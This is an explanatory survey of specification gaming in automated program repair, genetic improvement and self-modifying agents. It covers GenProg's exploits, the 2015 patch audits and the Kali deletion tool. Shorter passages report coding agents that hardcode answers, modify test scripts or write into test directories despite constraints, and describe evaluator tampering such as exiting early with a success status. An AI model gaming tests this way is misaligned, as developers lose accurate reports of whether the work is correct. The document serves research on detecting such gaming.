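# Specification gaming in search-based code improvement and in agents that modify their own scaffolding

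## What it means to improve code against tests, and to game them

Automated code improvement uses one program to change another and keeps the changes that score well. A developer supplies code that is broken, slow or could simply be better, along with a way to measure it, usually a set of tests. A search then tries edits until the code meets the desired measurements. Researchers have built such searches since 2009, when the repair tool GenProg began to patch programs by mutating and recombining their statements. Language models now write many of the edits, and in systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, an agent improves its own code.

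These searches often return code that passes its tests but doesn't do what the tests were meant to check. This is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated measure while failing its purpose. Many machine-learning papers call it reward hacking, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper calls it objective hacking.

### The search loop

All of these systems run the same search loop. In each round, the system generates a changed version of the code (a candidate), runs it, scores the outcome, and uses the score to select which candidates to keep or to change next. The loop stops when a candidate reaches the top score or the budget runs out.

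The number that ranks the candidates is the fitness function. In their survey of program repair, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) give its usual form. A candidate that does not compile scores zero, one that passes every test gets the maximum, and any other candidate scores

W₁ × (tests that passed before and still pass) + W₂ × (tests that failed before and now pass),

where W₁ and W₂ are weights. The tests that passed before stand for behaviour worth preserving, and those that failed stand for the bug.

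The evaluator is the code and data that compute the score. It includes the tests and their reference outputs, as well as any timers and logs the score depends on. The test oracle is the part of the evaluator that determines whether the output for a given input is correct. In an ordinary test suite, the oracle is an expected value that someone wrote next to the input.

Program repair, genetic improvement (the same kind of search, applied to programs that already work) and self-modifying agents put different objects through this loop.

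| | What the loop changes | What it runs | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair | A program with a known bug | A test suite with at least one failing test | Tests passed |
| Genetic improvement | A working program | Tests and a sample workload | Speed or energy use, among versions that still pass |
| Self-modifying agent | The agent's own scaffolding | The agent, on a set of tasks | Share of tasks solved |

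Scaffolding, or the harness, is the code, prompts and tools around a language model that make it an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is its scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A self-modifying agent edits Σ, usually with θ fixed, and uses a measured score to decide which edits to keep. Unlike in program repair, the agent produced in one round proposes the edits for the next. The scoring step works as it does in program repair and has the same weakness.

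### A score over a few inputs

Let D be the set of all inputs that a program may receive, and let o(x) be the output that the developer wants for input x. The tests cover a finite part of D, called T. The search maximises

S(p) = (number of inputs x in T for which p(x) = o(x)) ÷ (number of inputs in T),

while the developer wants p(x) = o(x) for every x in D. The score S is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and even a perfect S puts no constraint on any input outside T.

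The tests in T are the visible tests: the loop has access to their results and can optimise against them. A plausible patch is a change that makes the program pass all of them. It is correct if it also removes the defect and keeps the wanted behaviour, and overfitting otherwise. Gao and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a correct patch must behave the same as the human developer's fix. To tell correct patches from overfitting ones, researchers often use held-out tests, which check the same intended behaviour on inputs that are never available to the loop.

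In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) distinguish two ways a patch can overfit. They divide D into the inputs that the original program handles incorrectly and those it handles correctly. Incomplete fixing means that the patch repairs the program's behavior on only some of the first group. Regression introduction means that it breaks the behavior on some of the second, and many patches do both.

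A test suite determines only a small part of a function's behavior. For example, a function of two 8-bit inputs has 2^16 = 65,536 possible input pairs. If it has four possible outputs, there are 4^65,536 such functions. Ten tests fix the output for ten pairs, so 4^65,526 functions pass them all, a number with more than 39,000 digits. If the developer intends a specific output for every pair, only one of those functions is correct. A function picked at random from the passing ones would be right on about a quarter of the untested inputs, which is no better than guessing. Even a thousand tests would leave 4^64,536 functions.

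The bias of the search, rather than the tests, therefore keeps the result sensible. No real search draws at random from that enormous set. A repair tool makes small edits to a program that is already nearly right, and a language model proposes code that resembles what people have written before. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about random search over edits, saying that its output would depend heavily on the search heuristics and that there would be little assurance of the patches' quality.

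Gao and colleagues defend a bias toward small fixes because a small fix has less room for special cases. In one of their examples, a loop should check whether a character occurs in a string, but it stops one position early. An overfitting patch instead checks whether the character is "?" or "!", the only two characters the tests search for. The smallest patch just moves the end of the loop. Preferring small fixes is a reasonable heuristic, but it doesn't guarantee a correct patch. As printed in the survey, the small fix lets the loop run one position past the last character, and none of the three tests would reveal this.

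### A patch that passes every test

The triangle program that Lyu and colleagues use as their running example takes three side lengths and names the kind of triangle:

```
if (a <= 0 || b <= 0 || c <= 0)  return INVALID;
else if (a == b && b == c)       return EQUILATERAL;
else if (a == b || b == c)       return ISOSCELES;   // faulty
else                             return SCALENE;
```

The faulty line omits the case a == c, so the program fails one of its six tests by returning SCALENE for sides 2, 3, 2. Two of the tests do not execute the faulty line. The other four require the new condition to be true for (2,2,3), (2,3,2) and (3,2,2), and false for (2,3,4). Lyu and colleagues give this requirement to a synthesis engine, a tool that assembles expressions from given ingredients, here the three variables, integer constants, and relational and logical operators. They write that the engine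 will produce the correct fix, which adds `|| a == c`.

It need not. The following patch, which is not from their paper, uses the same ingredients and meets the same requirement:

```
else if (c != 4)                 return ISOSCELES;
```

This condition is also shorter than the correct one. An engine that tries short expressions first would return it, or something equally silly, before reaching the right answer. An engine that prefers few changes to the existing line would instead keep the two comparisons and add the third. Preferring the smaller fix can therefore lead to either the wrong condition or the correct one, depending on how the engine measures size.

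| Sides | Visible test? | Right answer | Original | With `c != 4` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | yes | ISOSCELES | ISOSCELES | ISOSCELES |
| 2, 3, 2 | yes | ISOSCELES | SCALENE | ISOSCELES |
| 3, 2, 2 | yes | ISOSCELES | ISOSCELES | ISOSCELES |
| 2, 3, 4 | yes | SCALENE | SCALENE | SCALENE |
| 5, 6, 5 | no | ISOSCELES | SCALENE | ISOSCELES |
| 4, 5, 4 | no | ISOSCELES | SCALENE | SCALENE |
| 3, 4, 5 | no | SCALENE | SCALENE | ISOSCELES |

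The patch raises the test score from five out of six to six out of six. But of the 505 ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10 that form a triangle, the original program labels 440 correctly and the patched program labels only 218 correctly. In the terms of Yu and colleagues, the patch repairs 59 of the 65 faulty inputs and breaks 281 of the 440 healthy ones.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true objective. A one-line edit shows that these six tests do not meet that standard.

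Even the correct fix repairs only this one defect. Sides of 1, 2 and 5 cannot form a triangle, because the two short sides add up to less than the long one. The program labels them SCALENE with or without the fix, and no test covers this case.

### Three routes to an undeserved pass

The condition `c != 4` passes because it fits the tested inputs. In the most obvious example of this, from Lyu and colleagues, a program should square its input, and the tests check that 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. The patch consists of two if-statements that return those values. Often the fit is less obvious. Gao and colleagues describe a function that copies n characters and crashes when n exceeds the space available. In all three of its tests, the right number of characters to copy happens to be three, so a patch that stops copying after three characters passes them all.

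A search can also remove behaviour that no test covers. Suppose the evaluator is a static analyser, a tool that looks for bugs without running the code, and it reports a memory leak. Gao and colleagues point out that deleting the line that allocates the memory silences the report, but the program then no longer does its job. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues note that if a test checks only that a program raises no exception, deleting the code that raises the exception is enough to pass. A search can find such deletions easily because deleting is about the simplest edit there is.

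The remaining route is to change the evaluator and leave the program's faults in place. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this as test-oracle tampering, which covers changes to tests, assertions, expected outputs and the stored files that tests compare against. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) adds programs that exit early with a success status, which a test runner records as a pass if it checks only the status. A larger T makes fitting and deletion harder, because both exploit the inputs that T leaves out. Tampering alters the computation of S itself, so adding tests doesn't help if the candidate can access those too. This depends on which files the developer lets the candidate read and write while it runs.

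### Intent, and the dispute over the word

None of these routes requires a program that intends to cheat, because selection alone is enough to produce gaming. Suppose the proposing step only writes random expressions into the faulty line of the triangle program. Eventually it writes `c != 4`, the evaluator returns six out of six, and the selecting step keeps the patch. No part of this process represents the tests as an obstacle or the developer as someone to deceive.

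The same holds for reinforcement learning, where a score adjusts a model's behaviour instead of picking among programs. According to *Coding or Cheating?*, training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution. DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to the misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Language models complicate this because they can write about the tests while working around them. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests and then wrote a new file into the test directory anyway. This matters a good deal for how far one should trust the model, but less for what the loop selects, because the loop would have kept a high-scoring change whatever the reasoning behind it.

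Authors disagree about whether overfitting counts as gaming. The repair literature describes overfitting without using that word. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), for example, attributes it to the incompleteness of the tests that guide the search. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) requires only that an action scores highly and that developers or users did not intend it, and an overfitting patch meets both conditions.

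Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measure gaming in the broad sense in *SpecBench*. They give coding agents a written specification and visible tests of single features, then run held-out tests that combine those features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining and grouping separately, and a held-out test may need both in one query. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, and they count any positive gap as gaming. They justify this by noting that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification, so a system that complied with it would pass both sets.

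This conclusion seems premature, because an agent that honestly tried to build the database but got the interaction of two features wrong would show the same gap. Zhao and colleagues also find that weaker models have larger gaps, which a lack of skill would explain at least as well as a greater tendency to game.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of programming problems with many opportunities for agents to cheat, uses a narrower definition. It counts hardcoded answers and altered tests as reward hacking. It treats heuristic solutions, such as code that handles small inputs correctly and returns 0 for all large ones, as ambiguous, since they may be the best effort of an agent that cannot solve the problem. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code hardcoded answers in 2.1% of cases and gave heuristic solutions in another 20.7%, so its rate of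 gaming is about 2% or about 23%, depending on whether heuristic solutions count.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, also treats heuristics as a separate category. It judges acts instead of outcomes, so a run counts as reward hacking if the agent hardcodes an answer or modifies the test files, even when the solution is correct. In one EvilGenie run, Google's Gemini modified the test script, although its solution passed the original script too. Gabor and colleagues count this as reward hacking, and it would also count under Gomez's rule. Comparing visible and held-out test scores would not reveal it. Strictly speaking, it is not specification gaming, because the code does what the developer wanted, but a developer would still want to know that the agent had changed the evaluator.

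The word "reward" can also mislead, because a score is not always used to train the model. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes "task gaming" for what a model does at deployment, when nobody knows how the behaviour arose. A comment under the post quotes a footnote in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, so cheating there is evidence of what they learned in training. Most self-modifying agents are in a similar position, since their score determines which edits are kept but the model's weights stay fixed.

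## Genetic program repair and its first exploits, 2009 to 2014

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced GenProg, which repairs programs without needing a formal specification. Le Goues, one of its developers, wrote in her 2013 dissertation that general automated repair was unheard of in 2009 but had its own sessions at the top software engineering conferences four years later. GenProg produced some of the earliest recorded cases of a repair tool gaming its tests.

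### How GenProg searches for a patch

Genetic programming is a random search modelled on evolution. It keeps a population of candidates, favours those with high scores, and makes new ones by mutating candidates and combining pairs of them. In early versions of GenProg, each candidate was a copy of the whole program, which took too much memory when the program was large. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) covered 105 bugs, and for at least 36 of them a population of 40 to 80 copies did not fit in the memory of one rented machine. Each candidate in the study was instead a patch, meaning a list of edits such as "replace statement 81 with statement 44".

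The 2012 version starts by running the tests and logging which statements each test executes. It then gives every statement a weight:

- 1.0 if only failing tests execute it
- 0.1 if any passing test executes it
- 0 if no test executes it

Fault localisation assigns a weight to each statement, and a mutation picks a statement at random in proportion to these weights. With equal probability, it deletes the statement, inserts another statement before it, or replaces it with another statement.

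GenProg copies any statement it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a program with a mistake in one place often has correct code for the same task in another. The web server nullhttpd fits this assumption. Its code for POST requests, which send data to the server, uses the length the sender states without checking it, so an attacker can give a negative length and overflow the memory set aside for the data. Another function in the program does a similar job but checks the length first. *GenProg*, another 2012 paper, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a repair that sends POST data through that function.

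Relying on existing code rules out some good patches and some bad ones. GenProg could not repair the triangle program because no condition already in it distinguishes sides 2, 3, 2 from sides 2, 3, 4. For the same reason, it could not have produced `c != 4`. Of the three edits, only deletion copies no existing code, so it is available even when the program contains no fix.

In a step called crossover, GenProg combines two patches by joining their lists of edits and then dropping each edit with probability one half. It does this twice, once with each list first, to get two offspring.

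GenProg's fitness function gives each originally failing test twice the weight of a passing one. To save time, GenProg scores candidates on all the failing tests and a random sample of the passing ones. It runs the full suite only on candidates with a perfect score on the sample.

The earlier version gave failing tests ten times the weight of passing tests. With five passing tests and one failing test, a candidate that fixed the bug but broke the other five tests would have scored 10, while the unmodified program scored 5. That candidate could not be the final answer, but it was more likely than the unmodified program to be selected as a parent.

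The search begins with 40 random patches and ends when a patch passes every test, or after ten generations or 12 hours. The winning patch usually contains many irrelevant edits, so GenProg then minimises it, discarding edits until every remaining one is needed to pass the tests. Minimisation protects untested behaviour from stray edits, but it can't remove a harmful edit that makes the failing test pass.

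### Fifty-five repairs for $403

Le Goues and colleagues ran GenProg on 105 bugs in eight open-source C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. Together the programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. GenProg found patches that passed every test for 55 of the bugs. Renting the machines from Amazon cost $403 for all 105 attempts, or $7.32 per repair, and a successful search took 96 minutes on average.

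The result was persuasive partly because the researchers chose the bugs systematically. They searched each program's history for versions in which developers had made a failing test pass, and used every such bug they could reproduce, up to a cap for each program. This meant that a human had thought each bug worth fixing. GenProg's success also had no significant relationship to a bug's reported severity, which made it harder to argue that the tool fixed only trivial bugs.

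GenProg's repairs also compared well with human work on price. The backup company Tarsnap had paid outsiders an average of $17 for each non-trivial fix, and one of GenProg's repairs closed a type of security hole for which other companies paid at least $500. The work won a bronze award for human-competitive results, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

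But the study had shown only that the 55 patches were plausible. Le Goues and colleagues compared two in detail with the human fixes and judged both functionally equivalent. When they let every search run to completion, they got 318 distinct patches, and acknowledged that they had not inspected them all. A later re-examination found that most of the 55 patches were incorrect.

The repairs were also concentrated in two programs. PHP and the image library libtiff accounted for 45 of the 55, while GenProg repaired 10 of 37 bugs in the other six programs. The price excluded the cost of writing the tests and having a developer check each patch. A lead engineer at Mozilla told the researchers that their costs would be "incredibly cheap" if they carried over to his project, but warned that the fix had to be the right one.

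### Empty output and a deleted reference file

In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a talk on the field's progress and mistakes, Weimer (2013) described first-hand what GenProg did when the tests were weak. He compared automated repair to a child who gets into the bathtub and then complains that "you didn't say I had to wash".

One of his examples is an early attempt to repair nullhttpd. The team had five passing tests, none of which sent an ordinary POST request, and GenProg removed the POST feature. Fault localisation made this removal of untested behaviour more likely. Le Goues and colleagues illustrate the bug with an 18-line version of the server's code, five lines of which run only during the attack. If each line counts as one statement, the 2012 weights direct about 79% of mutations to those five lines, and about one mutation in four deletes one of them. Because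 no test covered POST, the search concentrated on the POST code, and deleting it carried no penalty. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg found a repair that kept POST.

The sorting exploit came from a trial of GenProg by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The program was supposed to sort its input, and the tests checked that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair always output nothing, which passed because an empty list is in sorted order. This repair also removed behaviour that the tests didn't check, but the gap was in the test oracle, not the choice of inputs, so more lists with the same check would not have helped. Weimer says that more tests gave a better repair, which can only be true if the new tests checked something else, such as whether the output contained the same items as the input.

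In the third example, GenProg was repairing compiled or assembly code. The tests compared the program's output file with a trusted output file. GenProg's repair deleted the trusted file and output nothing, which the tests counted as a pass. This is evaluator tampering. Unless something restores the file after each run, one candidate's deletion can also corrupt the scores of candidates tested after it.

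Weimer does not say how anyone noticed these exploits. All three patched programs passed every test, so no one could have noticed from the score. Someone must have read the patches or looked at what the patched programs did.

Another exploit relied on a bug already in the evaluator. When a program ends, Unix reports a status that packs an exit code and a crash signal into one number. After a crash, the exit-code part is zero, which is also the code for success. PHP's test system and the code that connected it to GenProg interpreted this status differently. GenProg's repair made PHP crash every time, and the connecting code recorded each crash as a pass.

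Some candidates caused trouble that brought them no benefit. They killed the process that had started them, or used so much memory that the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg itself. Others sent so many emails that Amazon warned the team about suspected spamming. These were failures of containment, not specification gaming. Programs that slept forever came closer to specification gaming, because GenProg's check for infinite loops measured processor use, and a sleeping program uses almost none.

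Weimer proposed asking of any test whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. These checks are easy and would have exposed the sorting tests and the misread crashes, but not the other two exploits. An empty web server fails the tests that request a page, and an empty program fails the comparison as long as the trusted file is still there.

A test can also fail Weimer's check and still be useful alongside other tests. For the web server lighttpd, Le Goues and colleagues used a test that passes if an attacker does not receive the system's password file. A server that does nothing would pass this test but fail the accompanying tests, which request ordinary pages.

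None of these accounts reports how often such exploits occurred. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes why they were rarely published. Researchers treated them as obstacles, fixed the bug, reran the experiment and told the story to colleagues. The paper collects 32 fact-checked anecdotes from people who worked on evolutionary search, chosen from 90 submissions. Its co-authors include Forrest and Weimer of the GenProg team. The selected anecdotes are good evidence that a search can exploit a badly chosen fitness function, but they can't show how often this happens.

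### Searching for programs that use less energy

Genetic improvement starts from a program that already works, so the search uses the tests only to reject candidates that fail, then ranks the rest by running time or energy use.

This changes the incentive to delete code. In program repair, deleting code whose effects the tests don't check leaves the score unchanged unless it also makes a failing test pass, whereas in genetic improvement it raises the score directly, because the program passes the same tests while doing less work. Deleting code that never runs during the measurement doesn't improve the score, and minimisation can put it back. The code most at risk is therefore code that runs on the measured input but matters only on some other input.

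Schulte, Dorn and colleagues (2014), in *Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy*, built a search of this kind. It copies, deletes and swaps instructions in a program's assembly code, the low-level form that a compiler produces. They ran it on eight programs from PARSEC, a standard set of benchmarks, using one AMD server and one Intel desktop. For each program, the search used the smallest supplied input that ran for at least a second.

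They then generated 100 held-out tests for each program, mostly by choosing random valid command-line options. Such tests are easier to create for genetic improvement than for repair, because the original program is assumed to be right and can serve as the test oracle. Anyone can run both versions on a new input and compare the outputs, without writing down the expected answer.

| Program | Energy saved, AMD | Held-out tests passed, AMD | Energy saved, Intel | Held-out tests passed, Intel |
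|---|---|---|---|---|
| blackscholes (finance) | 92.1% | 100% | 85.5% | 100% |
| bodytrack (video tracking) | 0% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| ferret (image search) | 1.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| fluidanimate (fluid simulation) | 10.2% | 6% | 0% | 31% |
| freqmine (data mining) | 3.2% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| swaptions (pricing) | 42.5% | 100% | 34.4% | 100% |
| vips (image processing) | 21.7% | 100% | 20.3% | 100% |
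| x264 (video encoding) | 8.3% | 27% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 22.5% | 78.1% | 17.5% | 91.4% |

The table shows savings on the input used during the search. Every optimised program passed all its visible tests, and most also passed the held-out ones. The failures were concentrated in two programs. On the AMD machine, the optimised x264 handled every held-out input but did not seem to work at all with some options. The optimised fluidanimate failed on many changes to its input, including changes in size.

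On Intel, the modified vips passed all 100 held-out tests but gave different answers from the original on PARSEC's other supplied inputs. One change the search made to vips deleted a call that fills a region of an image with zeros, which Schulte and colleagues describe as unnecessary work. They don't connect the deletion to the failure on Intel, but clearing memory can look unnecessary until some input causes the program to read the region before writing to it.

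The largest saving, on blackscholes, came from a feature of the benchmark that a real finance program would have no reason to include. The calculation runs so quickly that the benchmark repeats it many times in an artificial loop, and the search found ways to skip the repeats while still producing the right output. Without blackscholes, the average saving falls to 12.5% on AMD and 7.8% on Intel.

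The energy score was itself a proxy. During the search, Schulte and colleagues estimated energy from the processor's counts of events such as instructions and cache misses (occasions when data has to come from slower memory), with an average error of 7%. On AMD, the fitted formula gave cache misses a negative weight, so a program with more misses per cycle got a lower power estimate, all else being equal. For bodytrack on AMD, the search returned a version with 19,656 edits and a lower energy estimate. A meter at the wall socket showed no saving, and the new version failed 8% of the held-out tests. The meter revealed the false saving because the search had no access to its readings.

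### Accepting a loss of function

Researchers in this field tolerated some loss of function. Schulte and colleagues argue that "relaxed semantics", meaning small departures from the original program's behaviour, can be acceptable if they reduce energy use. For example, if a data centre runs a program on only one kind of input, the program's behaviour on other inputs doesn't matter. They add that developers who need the original behaviour can generate more tests from the original program, although this makes the search slower.

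Le Goues and colleagues on the GenProg team made a similar argument about security. One of their repairs stopped an attack on PHP by disabling single-character replacement in text, so that the function returned its input unchanged. They wrote that disabling a feature to block an attack is often legitimate, since many systems already have a safe mode or a read-only mode. They defended removing POST from nullhttpd as a quick fix in much the same way.

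This argument is reasonable when the developer knows what the patch disables, but the PHP case shows how easily a developer could miss it. The repaired PHP failed none of 100,000 additional randomly generated requests that the original had passed, and it served a day's traffic to a university room-booking system with little loss. Le Goues and colleagues knew about the missing feature because they had examined the patch. When they looked at how the booking system used the function, they found that a few calls were there to make text safe to include in database queries. The system remained secure because it had a second safeguard. A site without one could have created a new security hole by installing this patch to fix the original one.

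Someone who never uses the options that broke x264 could sensibly accept the AMD version for its 8.3% energy saving. But the optimised fluidanimate on Intel failed 69% of the held-out tests and saved no measurable energy. A developer with only the visible tests and the estimated energy score could not have told these cases apart. In *Automatically Exploring Tradeoffs Between Software Output Fidelity and Energy Costs*, Dorn, Lacomis and colleagues later weighed output accuracy against energy during the search, so that the developer can see the loss of accuracy before choosing a version.

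## The 2015 audits of automatically generated patches

GenProg's developers counted a bug as fixed when a patch passed every test. In 2015 two groups checked whether patches that met this standard really fixed the bugs. A group at MIT re-ran the patches that GenProg and two related tools had produced for large open-source programs. The other group, which included Le Goues of the GenProg team, ran repair tools on small student programs and evaluated the patches with held-out tests.

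### Re-running the reported patches

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined GenProg, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair makes the same kinds of edit as GenProg but tries them at random instead of using a genetic search. AE tries every possible single edit in turn, skipping those it can show to be equivalent to earlier ones. RSRepair's perfect score came from a favourable sample, because its developers had tested it only on 24 bugs that GenProg had already reportedly fixed.

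The MIT group applied each published patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared the output with the correct output to see whether the patch was plausible. They then read each plausible patch to decide whether it was correct.

| System | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
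| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

GenProg's developers had published 414 patches, from up to ten runs per bug. Of these, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. For RSRepair, the group checked only the first five patches for each bug, 120 in total, and found 44 plausible and 4 correct.

For every plausible but incorrect patch the group examined, they wrote a test that the patch fails and the developers' own version passes, so the verdict doesn't depend on their opinion. For the patches they classified as correct, they read the code and judged each patch equivalent to the developers' change.

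The group concluded from the programs' histories that 36 of the benchmark's 105 "bugs" were not bugs. In those cases, the developers had deliberately changed what the program should do, so the older version failed the newer test.

### How an immediate exit counted as a repair

GenProg reported 55 repairs, but for 37 of them, no patch passed the original tests when the outputs were compared. All 37 were in PHP and libtiff, where 8 of the 45 reported repairs were plausible, meaning that at least one patch passed. All ten reported repairs in the other six programs were plausible.

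PHP's developers wrote their test script in PHP, so running it requires a PHP interpreter. GenProg's test harness, the code that connects the search to the tests, used the patched version of PHP as that interpreter. If a patch made PHP exit immediately with code 0, no tests ran, but the harness counted the zero as a pass. Qi and colleagues show one such accepted patch in their conference slides, which reduces PHP to `main(){ exit(0); }`. The harness also counted crashes as passes, the fault that Weimer had described in 2013. Of the 167 PHP patches that GenProg accepted, 138 failed at least one test.

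The fault in libtiff was simpler, as 73 of its 78 test scripts checked only that the tools returned exit code 0, without checking the image they produced. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches, 137 of which gave wrong output on the existing test inputs. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy because it tests for something easier than correct output.

Qi and colleagues attributed the implausible patches to "experimental error" in the first version of their report, and to errors in the evaluation infrastructure in the published paper. The later wording seems fairer, since they understood that libtiff's own developers had written the libtiff scripts. Those scripts were probably adequate for their original purpose, because a human developer is unlikely to submit a version of libtiff that exits without doing anything.

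RSRepair used GenProg's testing code, and AE's results had the same pattern of faults. Only 5 of RSRepair's 75 libtiff patches were plausible, as were 5 of AE's 17 for libtiff and 7 of its 22 for PHP. Much of the similarity in the three tools' success rates on the benchmark came from a shared evaluator, so it should not be read as independent confirmation. Checking whether an empty program could pass the tests, as Weimer suggested, would have exposed the faults for both libtiff and PHP.

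### What the plausible patches did

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, either removing one statement or block or inserting a `return` or `exit` that stopped later code from running. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27. Many of the patches looked more complicated, and the researchers had to work out their effects in context.

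One of the libtiff patches opened a security hole. The bug it was meant to fix was in a check for integer overflow. A program that reads images may multiply a count by an item size, both taken from the file, to work out how much memory to reserve. If the count is huge, the product can exceed the largest number the variable can hold and wrap around to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. A check can reject such files, but the one in libtiff also rejected valid input.

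One test in the suite failed because the check fired when it shouldn't have, and no test required the check to fire. Deleting the check made the failing test pass without breaking any others, so the patch got a perfect score. It also reintroduced CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability from an earlier version of libtiff that could let a remote attacker run code on the victim's machine.

Several other patches followed the same pattern, in which a feature's only test is the one that exposes its bug. One left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-empty files. Another stopped PHP from setting elements of an associative array to whole numbers.

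Qi (2015), in a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, also examined the patches from GenProg's first two papers. Those papers covered 11 bugs, and 9 of the patches were wrong. One of the wrong patches was for `look`, a Unix program that prints the lines of a sorted file that begin with a given string. The patch replaced a statement in the search with `exit(0)`, so `look` stopped without printing anything. It passed the tests because the correct output in every test was empty. The two correct patches were for demonstration programs of fewer than 30 lines.

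Even GenProg's two correct patches on the large benchmark were deletions. One removed an obsolete check from PHP. The other removed Python's support for two-digit years, which the Python developers had decided to drop, so this was one of the 36 cases with no bug to fix. Only one of the three tools' correct patches added code. In that patch, AE repaired a PHP function that parses web addresses by copying an existing `if` statement to a second place.

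### Kali, a tool that only deletes

After finding so many disguised deletions, the MIT group built a tool called Kali that does nothing else. It has three kinds of edit:

- force the condition of an `if` statement to be always true or always false
- insert a `return` before a statement
- remove a statement, along with anything nested inside it

Kali ranks the program's statements by how many failing tests execute them, highest first. It breaks ties in favour of statements that fewer passing tests execute, and then of those that run later in the failing tests. It takes the top 500 statements and tries all the changes to conditions, then all the inserted returns, then all the removals. It accepts a patch that passes every test. The search uses no randomness or recombination, and it gives candidates no credit for passing only some of the tests.

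Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3. AE had the same totals, GenProg had 18 and 2, and RSRepair had 10 and 2 on a smaller set of bugs. In the group's bug-by-bug results, the 27 bugs Kali patched plausibly include all 18 of GenProg's. Kali had fewer than 1,700 possible patches to consider for each of the 27, while the older tools appear to have had tens of thousands. GenProg also needed someone to name the file containing the bug, whereas Kali searched the whole program.

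The comparison may be flawed because Kali ran with a repaired evaluator, while GenProg had run with the broken one. GenProg stops when a patch passes, so a false pass could have ended a search that would later have found a plausible patch. The group's reruns of GenProg make this unlikely to matter. The group repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch, using the repaired evaluator and adding tests to rule out the plausible but wrong patches. The 37 bugs without a plausible patch needed no added tests, so their reruns tested only the effect of the repaired evaluator. GenProg found no patch for any of them.

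For 27 of the benchmark's 105 bugs, a single deletion satisfies the tests, but it is the right fix for only three of them. A plausible patch for one of those 27 bugs is therefore no evidence that a tool can write a repair. Kali provides a baseline that a more elaborate tool has to beat before anyone credits its added complexity. The result depends on these test suites, and Qi and colleagues expect that deletion would work less well if the tests covered more of the functionality around each bug.

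The comparison also shows that genetic search gained nothing over plain deletion on these bugs, but it doesn't establish why. The group suggests that the tests gave the search too little guidance. Most of the bugs have a single failing test, so a patch can improve on the original program's score only by passing that test. Partly successful patches score no higher than the original, so selection can't favor them and the search is close to random. Consistent with this, RSRepair's developers had reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg.

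The other explanation is that GenProg's edits left few correct patches for any search to find. SPR, a later tool by Long and Rinard of the same group, uses a wider range of edits that can produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg's edits can produce only three of those. GenProg had already found correct patches for two bugs, so a better search over the same edits would probably have added little. The limited edits therefore look like the larger problem. Kali's results don't show how genetic search would perform with better edits and a score that rises gradually.

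### Student programs with two test suites

In the MIT audit, people judged whether each patch was correct. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used held-out tests instead, so they could judge thousands of patches automatically. They collected 998 buggy versions of six short C programs that students submitted in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The assignments included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

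Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description. The researchers generated the other by running KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's possible paths and generates inputs to exercise them, on the instructor's solution. They added tests by hand where needed to exercise every branch. In the main experiment, the repair tools could use the instructor's tests, while the KLEE tests were held out.

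The experiment used the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests and passed at least one. Smith and colleagues ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) 20 times on each version with each of four samples of the instructor's tests, for 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg produced a plausible patch for 59.9% of the versions and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests.

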